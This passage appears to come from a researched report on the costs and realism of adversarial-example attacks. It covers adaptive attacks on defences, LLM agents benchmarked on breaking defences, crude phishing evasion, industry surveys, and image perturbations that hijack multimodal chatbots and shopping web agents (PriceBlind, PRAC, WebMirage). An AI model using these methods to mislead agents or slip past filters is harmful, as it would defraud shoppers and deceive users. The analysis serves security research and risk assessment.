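Replacing a component only in the backward pass gives an imprecise gradient, so the attack often needs more steps. The real component has to stay in the forward pass, because replacing it in both passes failed completely against one defence and worked far less well against another. For defences that alter the picture at random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, as in the attacks on road signs. Where a long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

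They also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation still failing on some images. A developer can check for these signs without inventing a new attack, so testing a defence no longer requires some of the expertise it once did.

By 2020 developers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless found stronger attacks on all thirteen defences they examined, which reduced accuracy to substantially below what the developers had claimed.

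The researchers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had used. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why it might fail, wrote a loss to test the guess and chose a way to optimise it, then used what they learned to try again. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some had chosen a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have failed. Against several detectors, it helped to alter a picture so that its internal features matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Later attacks do much the same with image encoders.

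No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people cannot automate adaptive attacks.

Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed at least partly, and the two exceptions both used adversarial training. The researchers chose which defences to examine, so that proportion isn't the failure rate of defences in general, although the 2020 team says it reported every defence it had selected. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them.

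If breaking a new defence takes one expert two weeks at $100 an hour, the labour costs $8,000. A full AutoAttack run costs about a quarter of a cent per image, so $8,000 would cover about 3.2 million images. But the expert has to find the attack only once, so the labour cost per image falls from $8 for 1,000 images to less than a cent for a million.

### What public code removed and what it left

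Publishing an attack's code further reduces the work for the next person who uses it. Athalye and colleagues released code for all their attacks, along with their own versions of the defences, and Tramèr and colleagues also released code for their attacks. Of the 88 security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 51% came with public source code.

Attack libraries go further by collecting many standard attacks in one package. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox appeared in 2018, and *Auto-ART* (2026) cites it together with RobustBench, a public benchmark and ranking of defended models. Someone with a working model in a supported format can run PGD from a library without writing an optimiser, and AutoAttack also removes most of the tuning. In the handbag example, the attack overtook cropping by hand about ten times sooner with a ready-made tool.

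A gradient attack from a library still needs a model that runs and can be differentiated, and getting that far can take hours. To build a test of automated attacks, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, selected papers on 211 varied defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 papers to work. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of manual effort, usually because they depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. At an assumed three hours each and $50 an hour, the 165 failures would have cost about $25,000 in labour.

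When an attack from a library fails, the user has to work out whether the defence is strong or the attack is unsuited to it. The developers whose defences were broken in 2020 had good tools and mostly tried adaptive attacks, yet they wrongly concluded that their defences were strong. Attackers using phishing pages or malware must also still produce a valid page or program.

Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into ordinary computer systems, contains ready-made attacks on many common flaws, so exploiting one of those flaws takes little skill. Libraries of adversarial attacks offer the same convenience against undefended models and defences that someone has already broken, but an attacker may still have to analyse a new defence to find its weakness.

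### Language models as attackers

AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model can do this work as an agent, writing and running code on its own. It contains 51 implementations of defences from the 46 papers, plus 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within an L∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST.

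A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. By that rule, even AutoAttack would not break the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2017, which kept just over half its original accuracy under the attack. The benchmark includes at least one defence of this kind, so even an excellent agent might not reach 100%.

The March 2025 preprint tested several models. For the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues added newer ones.

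| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | March 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% | March 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% | July 2025 |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% | July 2025 |

The 13% is slightly uncertain because the preprint's text gives 6 of 51 defences (12%), while a figure caption gives 9. Either way, the older model did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the exercises but worse on the real defences. Success on tidy exercises is therefore a poor predictor of success on real research code.

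General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built a specialised agent that works through four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences the agent completed each step on.

| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 8 | 13 |
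| Attack with many steps | 6 | 11 |

Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came before it tried to compute a gradient. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Excluding those 16 defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 31%.

The later failures are closer to problems that human experts had already solved. In one case, the agent couldn't differentiate a component, so it made up a gradient by adding the pixel values, which gives no useful direction for an attack. When an obfuscated gradient stopped the final step, the agent never found the right fix, even though Athalye and colleagues had published several fixes seven years earlier. Giving agents the paper that described how to break a defence didn't significantly help.

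Carlini and colleagues report that running the agents cost $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 real defences in 51 attempts, at a cost of $4.34 per defence broken, while o1 broke 3, at $64 each.

Machine time could cost more. The evaluation took 24 to 56 hours on a computer with one GPU, but the preprint is unclear about whether this was for all 75 defences or for each one. At $2 an hour, machine time adds $0.64 to $1.49 per attempt if the hours cover all 75, and $48 to $112 if they cover only one. Even at the highest figure, the cost per real defence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke is about $960, below the $8,000 assumed for an expert. But the agent failed on nearly nine in ten of the real defences, and an attacker who needs to break a particular one can't substitute an easier one.

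These figures are out of date. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public table of attack runs, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there appears to be no published score for a 2026 model. The best single agent's score on real defences rose from 21% to 30% between the two 2025 versions, so current agents probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed algorithms for attacking language models, and that these beat more than 30 published algorithms.

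A higher score on AutoAdvExBench alone wouldn't show that expert labour has become cheap. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of its defences, and the language model being tested may have seen those attacks in training. A better test would use defences published after the language model's training ended, and give the same defences to experts who log their hours. It would also compare the defended model's accuracy after each attack. If experts reduce that accuracy from 90% to 5% and an agent reduces it only to 40%, the benchmark counts both attacks as successful.

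The cost would have to include failed runs, machine time and the work of setting up the agent and checking its results. The people who designed the agent's four steps in 2025 were experts in breaking defences, so stronger evidence would come from ordinary programmers who had never attacked a model. If most of them could use an agent to break a new defence within a day for under $100, the fixed cost would have fallen for many potential attackers.

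That would still cover only attackers who have the defence's code. Researchers could test whether agents can also replace the skill needed to attack a hidden system by rerunning the phishing contest with agents and novices, and recording hours of work as well as queries.

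## What a successful attack gains and which cheaper methods compete with it

A fall in the cost of an attack matters only if the attacker has no better option. Suppose a computed perturbation, meaning one that an algorithm searched for, succeeds with probability p₁ and costs c₁ per input, including its share of the one-off costs. The best crude method succeeds with probability p₂ and costs c₂. If a success is worth G either way, the perturbation is the better choice when

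(p₁ − p₂) × G > c₁ − c₂

Cheaper computation and fewer queries lower c₁ but don't change the left side. The handbag seller earned $10 per success and got 60% of photographs past the filter with perturbations and 40% by cropping, so the left side was $10 × (0.60 − 0.40) = $2 per photograph. If cropping had also worked 60% of the time, the left side would have been zero, and the seller would have had no reason to write code unless a perturbation cost less than the $1.50 spent on cropping.

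### Why attackers seldom need a small change

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) classifies attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | No compelling example found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
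| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most research on defences comes closest to the first row. The group counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face that restriction and found no convincing example.

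Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, has to get the stream past a program that compares it with the copyrighted broadcast, while keeping the fight watchable. Viewers will put up with cropping, a wide border or a camera pointed at a television, and pirates were already using such tricks in 2018. An invisible perturbation would give viewers a slightly better picture, which matters little to people watching for free.

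The stop sign is a harder case for the view that perturbations are a practical threat, because an attacker who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and hides the sign from every car, whatever software it runs. Both are also cheaper than a perturbation and succeed more often. Even the redesigned stop-sign attacks of 2023 caused violations in only 72% of simulated runs, although the attackers had complete knowledge of the detectors.

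A perturbation does have one advantage over removing a sign. People notice a missing sign and replace it, but a subtly altered one might stay up for months, which raises N, the number of times the attacker can use it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that stealth can make an attack last longer or make it easier to deny, but they argue that an attacker who can't manage a subtle change will usually make an obvious one instead of giving up.

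Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small changes helps little against large ones. They tested the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, the best defended at the time, which was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which people could still read easily. With no knowledge of the model, they needed a median of six queries to find a line that caused a mistake. In another test they changed only background pixels, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

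An attacker who can choose the input can submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training can make this easier. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained misclassifies about 13% of unaltered images, so an attacker needs about eight tries on average, whereas they would need 20 against an undefended network that misclassifies 5%.

### When a person also looks at the input

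The argument weakens when the input must fool a person as well as a model, because someone who sees the input would object to an obvious change. The need to preserve the original content alone doesn't weaken it, since the boxing match is still watchable after cropping.

A computed perturbation may not be an attacker's best option. Gilmer and colleagues consider an intruder who must pass for a particular employee at a checkpoint with a camera and a guard. Patterned glasses might fool the camera, but a good prosthetic mask could fool both the camera and the guard. If a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, a person may simply review the photograph, so mud or reflective spray is more useful.

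A phishing page has to get past a filter and then deceive its visitor, and crude changes can make the visitor harder to deceive. In the two user studies of *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages, 63% of phishing pages from the real web that had evaded a detector, and 85% of pages that the researchers had altered by adding typing errors.

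The share of visitors who fall for the page therefore drops from 49% to 37% with the evasive pages from the web. To gain from the changes, the phisher must get more than 1.32 times as many pages past the filter (49 divided by 37). If one ordinary page in ten gets through, more than 13.2% of the altered pages must get through, which is a modest increase. With typing errors, the factor is about 3.3. An invisible perturbation would keep all 49% of the visitors, so each page that gets through would be worth about a third more than with the crude methods now in use. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different pages.

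*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) made a stronger case for invisible changes in direct reply to the 2018 argument. In its example, a person asks a chatbot about a picture that is visible to both. If the picture looks tampered with, the person has reason to doubt the answer. An invisible perturbation avoids that suspicion while making the model answer confidently about a different picture from the one the person sees.

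In one demonstration, attackers perturbed an image of a news headline announcing a famous billionaire's death so that the model would interpret it as a photograph of Elon Musk. When asked who it was, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, named Musk. A reader who sees the headline above that reply will take it as confirmation of a death that never happened. The attack failed when the question was whether someone had died, because Grok found no other reports of the death and rejected the claim.

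The researchers used ordinary PGD on public CLIP encoders. In hundreds of attempts to make six commercial models misidentify people or accept sexual images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% depending on the model. An attacker can test images from a private account and publish only images that work, so the success rate in practice could be higher.

Faking a screenshot of a chatbot's reply is also easier than making a perturbation, and anyone can do it. But the perturbation produces a genuine reply under the chatbot's own account, where other users can check it.

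### What phishers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to check logos, compare a page's appearance with known sites and find login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It gave uncertain results for 9,174 of the pages aimed at the 40 most commonly imitated web domains and sent these to human analysts.

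Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they rejected had confused the detector only because they were unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo. The table shows how often each technique appeared in the 100.

| Technique | Pages |
|---|---|
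| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined techniques. Many of the changes stop software from reading the text in a picture, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. None of the changes requires a gradient, a substitute model or a long series of queries.

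The phishers had little opportunity to develop an attack by querying the detector. To learn how it had classified a page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's security product, visit their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. If each result took an hour, even the 39 queries that DPAttack needs on ImageNet would take 39 hours. A substitute model would avoid the wait, but it would have to resemble the detector closely enough for the attack to work on both.

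The study can't rule out computed perturbations. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made. An attacker might have blurred a logo on a guess or after an algorithmic search. Even if the researchers could recognise every computed perturbation, finding none in 100 pages would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3% of pages. They have published the 100 screenshots, so others can check their judgement.

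The choice of pages leaves a larger gap, because the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. It excludes any phishing page that the detector confidently passed as legitimate, and a well-optimised perturbation tends to cause that mistake. In the phishing contest, for example, entrants had to push each detector's estimated probability of phishing below 0.1. So although the study is good evidence that many phishers use crude methods with some success, it is weak evidence that none use better ones.

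This fits the view of Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, that the optimisation is not the expensive part of an attack. In the same 2022 discussion, he pointed out that many more common attacks already got past detectors, and asked, "why prioritize this one?" If he is right about the cost, making the optimisation free would hardly change a malware author's choice of attack.

### The record of real attacks

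The public record contains very few attacks of this kind. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of failures involving AI, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search misses reports that use other words, but the total would be small even if this one missed nine in ten.

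Two and a half years later, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) still found a "striking absence of documented cases" of malicious actors harming a working system with gradient-based adversarial examples. It counted more than 7,700 papers on adversarial examples in image classification that cited the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. The attacks it did find on vision systems were simple, such as wearing a mask.

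That assessment dates from February 2025, before the attacks on commercial multimodal models described earlier. The later research covered here reports no confirmed criminal use of a computed perturbation. Such use could go unnoticed or unreported, because a successfully altered image looks normal to a person, a victim may blame an ordinary model error, and a company that discovers an attack has little reason to announce it. Thefts and crashes would be harder to overlook, so the lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against frequent, damaging attacks than against quiet evasion of content filters.

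Apruzzese and colleagues suggest judging how likely an attack is by weighing its cost against its benefit.

| | Low cost to the attacker | High cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Very likely | Likely |
| Low benefit | Likely | Unlikely |

The defender then combines this likelihood with the damage the attack would do to get the risk, and compares that risk with the cost of a countermeasure. The defender needs to estimate the damage separately because it can be very different from the attacker's gain.

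The grid alone would put too many attacks in the "very likely" corner. A perturbation that costs four cents and earns $10 belongs there, but the seller will still crop the photograph instead if cropping works as well. Apruzzese and colleagues separately warn against assuming that an attacker will use a sophisticated method where a simple one would do. With that correction, the grid still shows that the record could change if altered images had a use in which the benefit is high and the crude alternatives work badly.

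### Shopping agents as a new source of gain

*Position* (2025), a paper on mathematically proven defences, predicts that the danger will grow as companies put models into systems that people have an incentive to manipulate. For example, some people now let web agents choose products for them. In these programs, a multimodal model looks at screenshots of web pages and decides what to click. A dishonest seller is already allowed to upload product pictures, so they don't have to probe a filter or risk losing an account while searching for an alteration that works. One altered picture can also influence every agent that visits the page.

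Three studies from 2026 tested this in the laboratory.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) gave agents a choice between an expensive product and a cheap one, with instructions to buy the cheapest. Its attack, PriceBlind, alters only the picture of the expensive product. It searches for a change that raises the probability that the model will click on that product and also moves the picture's features toward the average features of 500 cheap products. On one agent, pursuing either aim alone succeeded less than half the time, and pursuing both succeeded 82% of the time. In some of the successful attacks, the agent read the high price correctly and still described the product as the basic option.

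Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, faced a different difficulty. A seller doesn't know where on the page the picture will appear, so there is no fixed click to aim for. Their attack, PRAC, works on attention instead, the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the model's output. It looks for a perturbation that will

maximise the average of log(A_picture / A_screen), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value j

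A_picture is the attention on the seller's picture while the model writes its answer, and A_screen is the attention on the whole screenshot. The average covers all five positions in the product grid and many random sets of competing products. On a mock shopping site, agents chose the altered product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the unaltered one, the rate expected by chance among five products.

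*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li et al., 2026) extended the attack to the browser's actions with a method called WebMirage. Many agents give the model a list of labelled page elements, and the model replies with some reasoning and a command such as "click 21". Ordinary code then extracts the command and discards the rest. WebMirage analyses this code and optimises only for the part of the reply that the code keeps. This shortened the target from 88 tokens (pieces of words) to 9.5 on average, and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. WebMirage also rearranges the page repeatedly during its search, because an element's label can change whenever the page reloads.

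Han and colleagues ran 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, and included only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item before the attack. They also followed each task to the end with one agent, which clicked on the altered item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%.

| Attack | ε | Knowledge assumed | Success | Cruder method in the same study | Models not used in the search |
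|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceBlind | 8/255 | The model and the page layout | 79–82% | "Best Deal" text 32%, pop-up 45% | 35–41% on three commercial models |
| PRAC | 8/255 | The model and the page structure | 83.7% | Text on the picture, 20–55% on three models | Works on fine-tuned versions |
| WebMirage | 16/255 | The model and the agent's code | 91.9% | Instructions hidden in page text, 5–10% | 81–94% on close relatives, 5–24% on other families |

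The high success rates all come from white-box attacks on open models. Seip and Hein argue that this setting is realistic because companies build agents by fine-tuning free models, and the attack carries over to the fine-tuned versions. WebMirage mostly fails against an unrelated model. Its success rate on retail tasks also falls from 93.8% to 73.2% when ε drops from 16/255 to 8/255.

PriceBlind is the only one of the three with reported results on commercial models, all from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). In its simplified test, the model saw one screenshot and gave one set of coordinates, and the attacker knew where on the page the product would be. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work on the agents people use in late 2026.

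None of the experiments involved a real sale. Han and colleagues swapped the pictures inside their own browser and uploaded nothing, so no marketplace processed the images. In a separate test, JPEG compression lowered WebMirage's success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%. Qian and Kang lowered PriceBlind's success rate below 10% by using a more robust image encoder and having the agent verify its choice before acting, but this also reduced ordinary accuracy.

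#### Does the perturbation beat a label?

These studies are unusual in testing crude methods alongside computed perturbations, which mostly did better. On Kimi-VL, an open model, writing text on the picture hardly helped the seller, while PRAC succeeded at least 96% of the time. The hidden instructions in the WebMirage study are a weaker comparison, because others had designed them to steal data that an agent types into forms, and Han and colleagues had to adapt them to shopping.

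On the commercial models, which attack succeeded most often depended on how much work the attacker had done. A PriceBlind picture computed on a single substitute model succeeded 13% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 19% for the words "Best Deal". Adding a second substitute raised the picture's success rate to 41%. The pop-up reached 22%, but a seller who can upload only a picture cannot place one on the page.

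Sellers have other crude options. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests a GPT-5 shopping agent that chooses among three packs of Diet Pepsi, with fake bestseller badges added to the picture of the least popular pack. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) uses automatic photo editing to improve a product's background and setting without changing the product. A better photograph is also legal. The "Best Deal" text is the closest thing to a fake badge in the PriceBlind comparison, and a good designer could probably make something more effective.

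But marketplace staff and human shoppers can see a false badge, and a marketplace can remove it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* gives this as the reason to keep the attack invisible in commercial fraud, where someone may inspect the picture later and it should look like a routine upload.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers send agents that behave as GPT-4o did in the test, and each sale earns the seller $10. The perturbation brings in 410 orders and the text 190, so the perturbation earns $2,200 more. If developing the attack takes $8,000 of expert labour, as assumed earlier for breaking a new defence, the perturbation becomes more profitable than the text after about 3,600 shoppers. With a ready-made tool and $200 of work, it does so after about 90. Seip and Hein have published their code, as have Han and colleagues, so the lower figure may be more realistic for a seller whose customers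 use a model that the code already supports.

The calculation assumes that no customer returns the product. A customer who asked for the cheapest product and receives an expensive one may well send it back. If half of them do, at no cost to the seller, both thresholds double. A marketplace that suspended sellers with unusually many returns could make the attack unprofitable without detecting a perturbation.

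## How companies, researchers and governments have judged the threat

In 2017 Lu and colleagues doubted that adversarial examples would work on a real road, and in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues doubted that attackers had much use for small changes to a model's input. Meanwhile, companies were starting to ask whether to prepare for such attacks. In February 2019 the market research firm Gartner published its first report on the subject, which advised software managers to prepare for corrupted data, stolen models and adversarial examples.

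### What companies feared in 2020

A year later, a Microsoft team asked 28 organisations how they protected their models, interviewing a developer and a security specialist at each (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*). All 28 called the security of their AI systems important, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks. Six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. One security analyst worried most about malware and fraudulent emails aimed at employees, and called attacks on models "futuristic".

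The interviewers also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with the data a model learns from | 10 |
| Model theft | Copies a model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data | 4 |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger in the model | 4 |
| Membership inference | Finds out whose data the model learned from | 3 |
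| Adversarial examples | Alters an input to cause a mistake | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | Alters an object in front of a camera | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could name only one attack, so one entry must be wrong, but the order is still clear enough. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. Physical attacks may have come last because none of the organisations made cars or drones. These explanations, and the organisations' worries about privacy and trade secrets, are about the damage an attack could do, not how much it would cost the attacker.

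Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity companies and none was a startup, so the average company was probably even less prepared. Apruzzese and colleagues list studies from the next two years that had similar findings. In 2021 Boenisch and colleagues found that many developers had never thought about securing their models. The same year, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the mobile apps they examined that used machine learning did not protect their models at all. An attacker could get white-box access to those models by doing little more than downloading the app and extracting the model. In 2022 Bieringer and colleagues reported that a third of the developers they interviewed felt insecure about adversarial attacks, but most didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a working system.

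### Gartner's forecast and what followed

Gartner predicted in 2020 that "by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples, as quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues. The attacks on record come nowhere near that share. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched in 2022 for incidents of evasion, the usual name for attacks with adversarial examples, they found only two.

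However, Gartner's own list of technology trends for 2020 referred more narrowly to 30% of "all AI cyberattacks", a forecast that is harder to dismiss. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes and described the following.

| What had happened | Participants |
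|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attacks not specific to machine learning | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Evasion and poisoning make up five of the 15 classifiable cases, or 33%. But two of the three evasion reports were about image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Without those two, the share is three of 13, or 23%. The third report was about job seekers who flooded a system with applications to find out what worked. These numbers are too small to show whether the narrow forecast was right, and they count people who remembered an incident, not attacks. The broad forecast was wrong by a very wide margin. Neither forecast distinguished computed perturbations from crude tricks.

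### The reasons practitioners gave

In the 2022 survey, 17.2% of participants thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was likely or very likely, while about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The researchers then described evasion in two sentences, without naming it, and asked participants to explain in their own words why it was or wasn't relevant to them. These were the most common reasons they gave.

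| Why evasion matters | Replies | Why it doesn't | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It harms the model's performance | 11 | An attacker can't get at the inputs | 11 |
| It is a problem, but not a security problem | 6 | It doesn't fit how we use the model | 10 |
| It is easy to carry out | 4 | Nobody has a motive | 7 |
| It is hard to defend against | 4 | We already have a defence | 4 |
| It leads to wrong decisions | 4 | It is hard to carry out | 3 |

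Only seven of the 103 written replies gave the attacker's effort as a reason. Four described the attack as easy and three as hard. Gaining access may also take effort, and cheaper computation and fewer queries don't help an attacker who can't submit even one input. One participant's company processed podcast audio stored with several distributors, so an intruder would have had to corrupt the files at more than one of them.

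Participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks, but having seen someone get around an AI system made no detectable difference to how concerned they were. A practitioner may therefore start to worry about an attack after reading about it, even if its cost hasn't changed.

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing platform, to find out why companies had so few defences. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and all but one had put no defence in place. The interviewees discussed the cost of defence rather than the cost of attacks. One said that a proper team would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Others had no time, or thought a bank would reject a defence that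 reduced accuracy at all.

Some also misjudged what an attack would require. One interviewee's company offered its models to clients over the internet, so anyone who could query them could have tried a black-box attack. He believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's own servers, so a fall in the price of queries would not have worried him.

### How many systems a cheaper attack could reach

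A larger survey in 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues), made it possible to estimate how much the fall in query counts matters. It asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box attack needs. The share rises to 34.6% for attacks that don't need the model.

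The researchers also compared the number of queries that outsiders could submit with the number that published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
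| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the papers fall in a range that practitioners chose less often than any other except the highest limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have been too generous to the attacker.

The same table shows what an attacker gains from needing fewer queries. An attack that needs more than 100,000 queries, as the original Boundary Attack did in 2017, could work against at most 16.7% of these systems. An attack that needs 39, DPAttack's median in 2026, could work against up to 44.4%, though the real figure would be lower because some query limits are below 39 and many of the systems don't process images. Still, the fall in query counts could have more than doubled the number of systems within reach. It would make no difference to the 36.5% that accept no outside queries.

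More recent evidence about companies is very limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, the researchers ran six such tests, and with the usual correction for multiple tests, only the association with an education in privacy would remain statistically significant. The survey does not show what companies thought of the cheap attacks on commercial multimodal models in 2025 and 2026.

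### The case against robust models for most companies

If few companies defend their models, that could be negligence or good sense. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in 2023 that it was mostly good sense. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning one that an attacker can't easily fool. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

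(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = A × p. For a model with 95% accuracy that receives one attack per 100 inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is therefore worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, before counting the extra cost of training it.

Real robust models have lost more accuracy than that. The CIFAR-10 network from 2017 classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. With a loss that large, attacks would have to make up more than 8% of all inputs for the robust model to make as few errors overall as the ordinary one.

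Errors don't all cost the same, though. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan: a bank can often recover money it lent to an honest customer by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

(1 − p) × z = r × p × (A − z)

With one attack per 100 inputs, the 2017 network breaks even when r is about 9, if it classifies attacked images as accurately as ordinary ones. But AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 44%, and using that figure in place of A − z raises the required r to about 18. AutoAttack requires white-box access, so the required r for a weaker attacker would lie between 9 and 18.

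The extra computation needed to train a robust model strengthens the argument, though perhaps by less than Raff and colleagues suggest. They write that a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. That range looks high for the standard method, because ten-step adversarial training needs 11 times as many passes through the network as ordinary training, plus any computation added by using a larger network.

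They rate black-box evasion attacks as realistic, along with attacks by someone who has partial knowledge of the model. They consider white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has easier ways to do harm. For most companies, they recommend cheaper controls, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, retraining the model every few months, and having people check a random sample of its decisions.

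Two of their cases show where these controls are enough and where they aren't. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face-recognition system, and issued $77 million in false invoices. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or registration in person would have helped more than a robust face recogniser. The antivirus company Cylance had a harder problem because it sold its detector to home users. Anyone could take the product apart, find the pieces of text it associated with harmless programs and add them to malware. Raff and colleagues regard robust machine learning as one of the few defences that could work against this.

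In this argument, the attacker's costs matter only through p, so a cheaper attack changes the answer only if it leads to more attacks. The 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues and the version presented at the AIES conference in 2025 contain the same 94.05% example and the same advice to most companies. By 2025, preparing an image that misled a commercial multimodal model cost only a few cents, but Raff and colleagues evidently did not see this as a reason to change their advice.

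### Judging by the worst case

Many researchers think companies should assume a far more capable attacker. As Apruzzese and colleagues summarise this view, companies shouldn't rely on keeping their models secret, and evaluators should assume the worst case because nobody can rule out that powerful attackers will attack a model later. Published attack methods also stay available as better ones are added, so a defender has to withstand the best attack that anyone will find while the system is in use.

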